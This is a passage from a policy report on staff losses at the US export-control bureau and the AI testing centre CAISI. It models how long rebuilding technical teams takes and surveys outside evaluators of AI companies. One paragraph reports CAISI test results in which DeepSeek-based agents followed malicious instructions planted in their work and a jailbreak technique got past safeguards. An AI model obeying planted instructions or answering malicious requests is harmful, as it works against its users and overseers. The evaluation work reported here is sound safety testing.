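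Many of the people who left BIS were senior. Ten of the twelve top posts in Export Administration have changed hands since the start of 2025, TTNews reports, and some have had three occupants. At least 13 officials at director level or above have left, nine of them after a decade or more at the bureau. The director in charge of semiconductor licensing has left, as have at least 15 licensing officers and several engineers.

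Business Standard names four of the officials who left. Matthew Borman, one of the most influential export-control officials for decades, joined a law firm after the administration pushed him out in spring 2025. Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, joined Caterpillar that August, and Kevin Kurland left in December after 28 years. Elizabeth Cannon, who ran the supply-chain office, resigned in January 2026. A BIS spokesperson said the changes in her office would strengthen it. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they did their jobs.

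BIS's total staff count may have recovered since. The bureau received a 23 per cent budget increase for fiscal 2026 and aimed to add 100 people by July, but most of the money was for enforcement. If it replaces a semiconductor licensing director with a special agent, its staff count stays the same but its licensing office is still short of an expert.

### Losses at CAISI

No comparable count exists for CAISI. ABC News reports only that some staff have left. In early 2025, agencies began dismissing probationary workers, who have few job protections. CAISI was probably more exposed to these cuts than most bodies, because it was about 15 months old and probation usually lasts one or two years. GAO found that 28 per cent of the Commerce Department's probationary employees left during 2025. But some of those were existing staff on trial as new managers, and across the agencies GAO studied, more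 than three-quarters of probationary employees who left did so voluntarily.

The leadership departures are better documented. CAISI's director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Fall's departure was confirmed on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

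In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's summary of a report in The Information. They would answer to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, ABC News had reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, but it did not say anyone had moved.

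Three people would be about a tenth of CAISI's staff. If they kept working on evaluations, the loss of expertise could be small. Critics are more worried that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

### Testing continued, but published reports stopped

CAISI could still carry out a large evaluation after the cuts of early 2025. That autumn it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards,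 the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI continued testing in 2026. It published its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and was still advertising for technical staff that summer. But reports that it had been told to stop publishing reached the Senate in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. ABC News found in November that CAISI had not resumed publishing.

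A staff shortage could partly explain this. A public report takes extra work because someone has to remove classified or commercially sensitive details and answer the developer's objections. A team without a permanent director might put that off and send short private briefings instead.

An instruction from above is still a likelier cause of CAISI's silence than staff losses. CAISI published a full technical report in May, and nothing suggests that in the following weeks it lost the people who wrote it. The silence conflicts with the president's AI Action Plan, which calls for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

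CAISI's internal records could settle the question. If it kept finishing evaluations at the same rate after May and sending them to other agencies, someone decided not to publish them. If it finished fewer evaluations as people left, staffing was a larger factor.

### Why licensing slowed

Most of the rise in average review times came before the departures. But BIS processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025, and both explanations are plausible for that drop.

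Shortly after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing. The pause lasted months and was in force in March 2025, according to a source and photographs of an officer's written procedures that Bloomberg examined. The photographs make this one of the better-supported claims about BIS, most of which rest on anonymous interviews alone. The order came before many of the senior departures, so those departures cannot have caused it.

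Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who took over BIS that March, then insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, several people told Bloomberg. His predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications. When companies complain about delays, he reportedly tells them to call him to get a licence approved. If he can approve a licence after a phone call, the application was probably not held up waiting for an engineer to review it.

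Kessler also urged staff to limit their contact with companies, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). An engineer who cannot easily ask a manufacturer how a product works will take longer to assess it, so a political decision can make the remaining experts less effective.

The administration disputes much of this. A Commerce spokesperson said in August 2025 that BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave security questions. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause. The person familiar with BIS said tighter control had not caused a backlog and blamed the lower output partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications.

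The total number of licences is not enough to tell who is right. If Export Administration lost a fifth of its staff steadily over 2025, a tenth were missing on average. If the shutdown also stopped all work for 43 days, output would be 0.9 × 322/365, or about 79 per cent of normal. That 21 per cent fall, which assumes no political interference, is close to the reported 25 per cent. The calculation probably overstates the shutdown's effect, because BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews.

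BIS could determine what caused the delays from the dates in its case files. Weeks of waiting before an officer opened an application would point to a lack of staff, while weeks of waiting after the officer and the other departments had recommended approval would point to Kessler's or Lutnick's office.

### The pause in Entity List additions

Accounts differ on how long BIS went without adding anyone to the Entity List. CBS News, citing its sources, reported 18 months. Warren wrote in her letter that there had been no additions since 9 October 2025, but she also asked why there had "only been four additions" in 2026. She may have meant the total number of rules BIS had published that year, which she also counted as four.

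The official record supports the October date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on 9 October, added 29 entries, of which 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. The next change was a removal that November (BIS, 2025). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. BIS announced the next additions, Megaspeed and six related companies, on 23 November 2026. The gap between additions was about thirteen and a half months.

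After Borman and other senior people left, BIS added 32 entities in September 2025 and 29 entries in October, so it could evidently still do this work. The additions ended just before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a year-long trade truce at the end of October.

The officials who choose companies for the Entity List also seem to have kept working. In 2025, a committee from several departments approved more than 100 companies that the Commerce Department then did not list, according to two sources in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). They included DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. People familiar with the matter said Kessler wanted to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain why the companies were not listed, and said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

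After approval, staff still have to check each company's names, aliases and addresses and draft the legal notice. A staff shortage could delay this work by a few weeks, but hardly by a year. BIS listed Megaspeed about two weeks after the company became part of a public scandal involving a former executive. Political pressure changed in those two weeks, probably without any change in the number of specialists.

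It is less clear which politicians were responsible. RedState's *Nvidia China Chip Scandal* (2026) relays an Axios report that Trump approved action in May, August and November against companies suspected of diverting chips, and that Lutnick stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly argued that the action would start a trade war with China. His department denied that one of the confrontations in the report took place. If Axios is right, the Commerce Department's leaders caused the delay, against the president's decisions. The Reuters story in The Straits Times instead presents the delay as part of the administration's effort to avoid a dispute.

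Lost expertise may have affected the quality of the Megaspeed listing. BIS left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says BIS had used the label for Chinese companies listed over access to advanced AI chips. He thinks the omission could be a mistake or a deliberate choice, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The article adds that other rules already cover the most advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission mainly affects weaker chips. Drafts of the listing would show whether someone removed the label or nobody thought to include it.

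### Delayed and simpler rules

The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months, and BIS did not write it. The bureau may have lacked people who could draft such a rule, or its leaders may not have wanted one. WilmerHale inferred a split between agencies, which favours the second explanation. Any earlier BIS drafts would show whether its staff were able to draft the rule.

In other cases staff had clearly begun the work. The supply-chain office had sent the White House a proposal to restrict Chinese drones for review, and the Commerce Department withdrew it months later, in January 2026. A similar rule on heavy trucks is on hold. Business Standard reports that the department had paused measures against imports from China and exports to it because of the trade truce.

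The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, shows how leaders can have expertise available and not use it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler the rule would be hard to carry out. The person familiar with BIS calls this account of the warning a misrepresentation. China cited the rule when it tightened control of its rare-earth exports, and BIS then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

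BIS still issued rules that loosened controls during the same period. It relaxed controls on exports to Syria and on firearms exports in September 2025, then on exports of some civil drones and AI chips in January 2026. In July it gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. A shortage of drafters alone would have delayed these rules too, unless they were much easier to write.

In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), the export lawyers Timura and Toussaint expect BIS to keep issuing rules that are less technically complex than before, "by choice or necessity". They see this as an opportunity for their clients but warn that simpler rules may cover far more transactions. Rules without fine technical distinctions need fewer engineers to write, but they require exporters to apply for more licences, which BIS needs staff to review.

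A lack of staff explains more of the disruption in work with allies than in other areas. Several people told Bloomberg that BIS's International Policy Office, which worked with other countries on export controls, is completely vacant. Nobody there can compare Dutch and American limits on chip-making machines, even if BIS's leaders want it done. But BIS has also chosen to leave the office empty while hiring hundreds of enforcement staff.

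### Enforcement continued, with a reported exception

Timura and Toussaint call enforcement an "island of continuity". BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before. It fined the chipmaking-equipment company Applied Materials about $252 million in February 2026 and the German company Bosch about $36 million in June.

These results are weak evidence about BIS's present staff, because cases take years. Bosch's violations, for example, involved a rule from 2020. If experienced investigators left in 2025, the effect on fines and convictions might not appear until 2027 or later.

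The reported exception is Nvidia. One source told CBS News that 50 or 60 investigations had involved its chips and outside companies, and that they were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. RedState cites a New York Times report that Kessler stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, and that the Justice Department has since taken it over. Lutnick's spokesman denies that Lutnick interfered, and Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

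According to RedState, former officials also told CBS that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement, had left the Commerce Department in 18 months. Those losses could have slowed difficult chip cases too. But they would explain why investigators took their leads to the FBI, as CBS's sources say they did, only if BIS no longer had the staff to pursue the cases. The case files should record who closed each investigation and the reason given.

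### Comparing BIS with other agencies

Nobody has compared BIS with a similar agency that lost as many people but kept its old leadership and policies. The nearest substitute is the July 2026 survey of exporters in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). In that survey, 30 per cent of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 per cent for the other agencies that review licences, such as those in the Defense and Energy Departments.

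According to GAO, Energy's workforce shrank by 15 per cent in 2025 and Defense's civilian workforce by 9 per cent, so all the reviewers belonged to shrinking departments. This suggests that BIS's lower rating reflects more than a staffing problem, but the evidence is weak. The difference in ratings amounts to about five companies out of only 31 respondents. The departmental figures also don't show staffing changes in the small offices that review exports, which may have lost nobody or half their staff.

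Many of the critical accounts come from former officials, some of whom lost their jobs, and several news organisations may have spoken to the same people. The fullest defence of BIS is anonymous too. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has an interest in finding failure. But criticism has also come from the political right, including from RedState, a conservative site, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not listed Megaspeed.

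The two explanations also overlap, because political leaders pushed out some of the experts. An official may resign over a decision, which leaves the post vacant while the decision stands. If the leaders later change course, the agency can quickly issue the licences and listings they held back, but it will still have to do new work without the people who left.

Warren asked BIS in July how many employees had left, how many it had replaced and whether having fewer staff had slowed licensing. On 20 November, the Commerce Department's inspector general began evaluating how BIS oversees advanced chips. Lutnick, who says he has "nothing to hide", faces a Senate hearing on 17 December, and the banking committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team*.

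## How long it takes to rebuild a technical team

An agency that loses many of its experts needs money and authority for new posts. It then has to recruit people, vet them, train them and regain the trust of the companies and agencies they will work with. Official figures show how long hiring and vetting take, but estimates for training and regaining trust are mostly guesswork.

### Funding and authority to hire

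The American government began its 2027 fiscal year in October without full-year budgets. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps agencies funded at largely 2026 levels until 11 December. The White House budget office appears to be preparing for another stopgap that would last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

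CAISI could end up with less money than last year. The loan that raised its resources from $10 million to about $15 million covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless some of the loan is left over or the Commerce Department finds other money, CAISI could afford about 22 people, a third fewer than before.

The administration has asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. The Senate bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is roughly three-quarters more than its 2026 budget. But the House Appropriations Committee adopted a bill that would cut science agencies, including NIST, by 31 per cent, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). Neither CAISI nor BIS can spend the proposed increases until Congress passes a final bill.

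The Commerce Department could act sooner. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of its $1.1 billion core research account. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $27 million would take about 2 per cent of that money. Managers can also write job descriptions and talk to candidates before a budget passes, but offering permanent jobs that early would be risky.

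### Hiring and security clearance

Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides this into 55 days from a manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 more until the recruit starts. OPM wants to cut the average to 80 days, a target it repeated in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*.

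Technical hiring can take longer. FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* reports that GAO took 105 days on average to hire IT managers in fiscal 2024. GAO's personnel office attributed the delay partly to interview panels of subject experts. A depleted agency has fewer experts to sit on such panels, and those who remain are covering for the people who left. If it skips expert interviews to hire faster, it may hire people who only sound qualified.

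Some posts also need a security clearance. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives times for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. ClearanceJobs, a site for clearance holders, reports a newer average for all cases, which officials presented to a committee on contractors' security.

| Stage | Average time | What the figure covers | Source |
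|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 101 days | All federal agencies, fiscal 2024 | MeriTalk |
| Hiring IT managers | 105 days | 45 recruits at GAO, fiscal 2024 | FedScoop |
| Secret clearance | 92 days | Fastest 90% of cases, late 2025 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Top-secret clearance | 205 days | Fastest 90% of cases, late 2025 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Top-secret clearance | 243 days | All cases | ClearanceJobs |

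The slowest cases can take far longer than these averages. If the two top-secret figures covered the same people, the slowest tenth would have waited an average of about 585 days (19 months). The two figures probably cover somewhat different groups and periods, so this is only a rough estimate.

Of the 243 days, investigators take 97 to check the applicant's background, and officials take another 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance. Hiring more investigators would therefore speed up less than half of the process. The quickest 90 per cent of investigations for the most sensitive posts now take 60 days, down from 157, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, so waits may lengthen again. GAO has also found that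 the clearance times agencies report are too unreliable for proper oversight.

The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing vetting start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and some records. Only about half of agencies supplied figures. Starting early does not by itself give recruits access to secret material, but they can learn the unclassified parts of the job.

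Suppose an agency starts the clearance process when a candidate accepts the job on day 55, and the recruit begins unclassified work on day 101. If learning the job takes six months, the recruit finishes training around day 284 and receives a top-secret clearance around day 298. If the agency makes the recruit wait for the clearance before starting work, training ends around day 481 instead of day 284.

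CAISI can use this overlap because it leads unclassified evaluations. BIS can use it less because more of its licensing work involves classified information. Hiring people who already have a clearance avoids most of the delay. The Defense Department takes about two days at most to accept a worker's existing vetting.

### A team that falls from 50 to 30

Suppose a testing team of 50 falls to 30, all of them fully trained. Nobody new arrives for four months, and then three recruits start each month until the team is back to 50. After that, the agency only replaces people who leave. A fifth of the staff leave each year, or about one in 60 each month. While the team is growing,

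next month's headcount = this month's headcount × 59/60 + 3

Assume also that recruits do no independent work for their first six months.

| Month | Headcount | Fully trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 50 | 45 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 |
| 14 | 50 | 34 |
| 17 | 50 | 41 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 |

The team is back to 50 people in month 14 but does not regain full output until month 20. Full output means 45 trained people, because even a stable team of this size has about five newcomers learning the job. Over those 20 months, the agency loses about 21 person-years of trained work, or nearly six months of the original team's output.

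Output is lowest in month 10, even though headcount has already recovered to 43, because experienced people have kept leaving and the first recruits are still in training. A minister who looked only at headcount would see a team at 86 per cent of its usual size, when it had little more than half its usual number of trained staff.

Newcomers usually do some useful work before they finish training, but they also take up their colleagues' time. If each needs a fifth of a trained colleague's time, the 17 newcomers in month 10 take up the equivalent of more than three of the 25 trained staff.

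The six-month training time is an assumption. An engineer who has already tested models at a company might need less, while one who has to learn export law might need more. If training takes a year, the team would return to full output in month 26. In month 16 it would have all 50 people, but only 23 of them would be trained.

### Hiring rate and attrition

The next table shows the month in which headcount returns to 50 under different assumptions. In each case, output takes another six months to match that of a stable team with the same turnover.

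| Recruits a month | 10% leave each year | 20% leave | 30% leave | 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 36 | Month 74 | Never | Never |
| 2 | Month 17 | Month 21 | Month 27 | Month 40 |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 16 | Month 18 |
| 4 | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 12 | Month 13 |

For an agency that hires three people a month, hiring rate matters more than attrition. Recovery takes seven months longer if it hires only two a month, but only four months longer if attrition doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. If it hires only one a month, attrition determines whether it recovers at all, because the largest team it can sustain is its yearly number of recruits divided by the share of staff who leave each year. With 12 recruits a year and 30 per cent attrition, it can sustain a team of 40.

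Even after a team has recovered, higher attrition leaves it with fewer trained people. A stable team of 50 has about 48 trained people if 10 per cent leave each year, but only 41 if 40 per cent leave.

A long wait for clearances also delays rebuilding considerably. If recruits can't start until they have a top-secret clearance, the first ones arrive after about ten months instead of four. With three recruits a month and 20 per cent attrition, the team regains its original headcount in month 21 and full output in month 27.

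### How fast real agencies have grown

UK AISI launched in November 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff about two and a half years later. If it lost a fifth of its technical staff each year, it would have had to hire about four a month, or slightly fewer if it inherited some at the start. Three recruits a month is therefore a reasonable assumption for a well-funded body that can hire foreigners. These figures don't cover training time or show whether hiring was steady.

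CAISI dates from the same month but has only about 30 people. At 20 per cent attrition, it needs six recruits a year to stay that size, so its small budget explains its size better than slow hiring does. Hiring speed would matter much more if Congress funded CAISI to employ at least 165 people, the number IFP thinks the AI Action Plan requires. At the same attrition rate, growing from 30 to 165 would take more than 11 years with three recruits a month, about five years with four, and under three years with six. A sudden budget increase would probably leave CAISI with money it could not spend on staff for some time.

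GAO's audit describes how BIS added staff after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022, Congress gave BIS $22 million. BIS could not use the money to add permanent posts, but the law let it appoint temporary staff outside the ordinary competitive rules. It created 57 temporary posts and, over the next two fiscal years, used direct-hire authority to move the staff in 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. This was a good way to hire people quickly and keep them, but it depended on BIS having permanent vacancies.

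BIS also received the 104 posts for its supply-chain office in fiscal 2023 and had filled 86 of them by September 2024. If the office started empty, it grew by about 3.6 people a month over the two years, close to the rate at UK AISI. The new office had 17 per cent of its posts vacant, compared with 6 per cent in the licensing and rule-writing office, 8 per cent in enforcement and about 9 per cent across BIS.

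These figures count filled posts and don't show how many of the staff were trained. The supply-chain office had produced at least one major result by January 2025, when BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. According to an anonymous report, about half of the office's staff have since left. If that is right, BIS lost them in about a year, after taking two years to build the office.

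Rehiring people who have just left is much faster. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration dismissed hundreds of probationary employees and withdrew nearly all the dismissals within about a day, the Associated Press reported. The Energy Department said fewer than 50 were dismissed. Managers had trouble reaching some of the employees because they had lost access to their work email. The agency could reverse the decision so quickly because the employees had not yet taken other jobs.

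If ten of the 20 people who left in the example above return immediately, headcount is back to 50 in month 10 instead of month 14, and the number of trained staff never falls below about 34. An agency that waits a year would probably get fewer of its former staff back, and some of those who returned would need to learn new tests or rules.

### What new staff can't get from the files

When employees leave, an agency often loses the knowledge needed to use the documents they leave behind. In 2016 BIS drew up a plan for its staffing and budgets from fiscal 2018 to 2022. It had measured which tasks its staff did, how often, and how long each took. BIS officials later told GAO they could not confirm that anyone had used the plan after fiscal 2017, because the employees associated with it had left.

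GAO had found no mention of the plan in the budget requests for the years it covered. BIS had once measured how long its work took, but by 2025 GAO was criticising it for not doing so. The document still existed, but the bureau had apparently lost the people who understood it and stopped updating it.

Similarly, a new engineer at CAISI can run an old hacking test and get a score without knowing that one task is impossible, or that a time limit was a temporary fix for an overloaded server. Comments in the code and a log of past failures help, but someone who still remembers the reasons has to write them.

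Licensing officers depend on case histories, but a file may record that BIS denied a sale to a company without recording that an engineer distrusted the stated use. A new officer who sees the same company on another application will know that BIS denied the earlier sale but not why. BIS can reduce this problem by requiring a short explanation of each difficult decision, but officers under pressure to finish cases may not want to write one.

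Contacts are harder to replace, because a successor could take over a contact list but would still have to earn the same attention from the people on it. At the British institute, chief technology officer Jade Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer.

Experienced testers also know things they may never have written down, such as when a strange result is worth another day's work. Newcomers learn this best by working with them on real cases. Recruits who arrive after the last expert has left have to learn from their own mistakes, so an agency should keep at least a few experienced people even if it plans to rebuild later. CAISI still had some experienced staff in July 2026, including Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI.

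### Regaining the confidence of companies and other agencies

CAISI kept its access to developers after losing staff in early 2025, although the losses may have made that access less useful. Three more developers signed testing agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, particularly if they were classified. But if it found little, developers have less reason to spend time on its tests. The quickest remedy would be a few skilled testers whose results companies can use.

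Political instability may do more damage than vacancies. CAISI lost two directors within a few months in 2026, and in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new testing agreements without explanation. A company that shares an unreleased model wants to know who will see the results and whether the arrangement will last, and hiring engineers cannot settle either question.

Other agencies and foreign governments also need to trust that CAISI's findings are free of political interference. Publishing regularly would reassure them, but nobody has measured how long regaining that trust takes. CAISI can rebuild it while recruiting, although a new director or another reorganisation could undo the progress.

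### Remedies on offer

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to write CAISI into law, cleared the science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for a full House vote in mid-September, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

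The bill would authorise $20 million a year, the most that House spending rules allowed the committee to authorise, according to Transformer. Appropriators would still have to provide the money. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, set the figure at $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that amount, and her party takes control of both chambers in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The larger figure may therefore have a better chance next year, though President Trump could veto a bill that included it.

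Legal status would help CAISI recruit because candidates could expect it to outlast a change of policy, though a president could still replace the director. The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into an agency of its own. A move could give CAISI more influence, but staff would face another reorganisation while trying to rebuild.

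Direct hiring is already available, and BIS's experience after 2022 suggests it works well for keeping temporary staff. It can shorten the 55 days before a candidate accepts an offer, but not the 46 days between acceptance and starting work, or the time for clearance and training. Halving the 55 days would let the team in the example recover about a month earlier. Hiring one more person each month would let it recover three months earlier, so money and good recruiters matter more than faster paperwork.

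In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technical recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least a third of outside recruits should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The goal could widen the pool of candidates, but a depleted team has few people to train early-career recruits. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) asks Congress to fund technical skills tests and personnel staff who know how to hire engineers. Both would help any agency that has money for new posts.

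Short government stints can bring in people who would not accept a permanent job. The first recruit to the US Tech Force started work in May 2026, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). The government had announced the programme in late 2025, so even this high-profile scheme took at least four months to bring in its first recruit.

If training takes six months, a team of 50 people all on two-year stints has only about 37 trained members at any time, and 25 if the stints last one year. Stints therefore work best for people who already know the job, or alongside permanent staff who maintain the test code and case histories.

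Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some other organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and from one another without charge. IFP considers these loans useful stopgaps but too small to support even its limited version of CAISI. The BRIDGE AI Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, would test a similar arrangement with national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill would apply only to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, so CAISI and BIS would need their own version.

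## What can stand in for government specialists

A testing team that loses two-fifths of its staff may need well over a year to recover, and developers will release several new models before then. In the meantime, independent evaluation organisations, federally funded research centres, allied institutes and AI tools can together do much of the specialist work of testing models. They are less help with export controls, because an outside engineer can analyse a chip but cannot issue a licence or question a suspect.

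### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluation organisation, much the same access as its own employees. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools like those Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that such evaluators can also observe training and talk to staff. UK AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models, so METR may now be better able than a government tester to explain why a model misbehaves.

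Anthropic's terms for access and publication depend on the evaluator. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them. Evaluators with a middle level of access can publish without approval. METR has the most access, and Anthropic has given up the right to block its reports. The company can still remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, but METR may describe what was removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

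In a separate study that began earlier, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the study harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

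That worry is reasonable, but officials who have only the public version cannot test its conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion. A government could ask to see the evidence in confidence, but it would need its own specialists to interpret it.

OpenAI has kept more control over what evaluators publish. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the report on METR's June study of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). For that study, METR received the final model, a second version it calls "railfree", and the model's unedited chain of thought. On 16 November OpenAI signed new agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level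 access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although developers supply access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

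Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially. Accenture is probably too big to depend on one client, but a harsh report could cost it business. A nonprofit that takes no fee has less to lose, but it still needs the company's goodwill to get access, without which it has little to report.

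The Associated Press points out that companies can limit an outside evaluator's access to their models or stop using the evaluator altogether. Six companies promised outside assessments in a White House accord in September, but the accord is voluntary and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The European AI Office, by contrast, can compel a company to admit outside experts. American and British officials can use METR's findings when they exist but cannot count on having them for the next model.

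Evaluators also cannot make a company fix the problems they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Licensing the evaluators

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, draft of June 2026) would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the organisation would judge whether the developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The developer would have to give the organisation access to its unredacted records, and the organisation would tell CAISI about any limits on that access.

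The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office gives a revenue cutoff of $500 million. It also says nobody could sue a verifier over losses from a model it had audited, which would remove one reason for the verifier to be careful. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

The plan would move much of the testing out of government but create new specialist work inside it. CAISI's director could grant a licence only after finding every part of the applicant's methods adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk, and would have to revoke it if new technology made those methods obsolete. To know whether a hacking test still works on the latest models, someone at CAISI would need much the same knowledge as the person who built the test. Expert panels could advise the director, but someone would still have to follow the models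 between meetings.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a revised licensing plan on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill puts an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing. It limits compulsory verification to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A separate yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the results.

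Verifiers would have to report at least every six months, so with about five leading developers, the government would receive around ten reports a year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting on a similar framework, argues that at this scale the government could do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new private market could. The government would then not need to license and supervise verifiers. But it would first have to hire testers, while METR and a few others already employ some.

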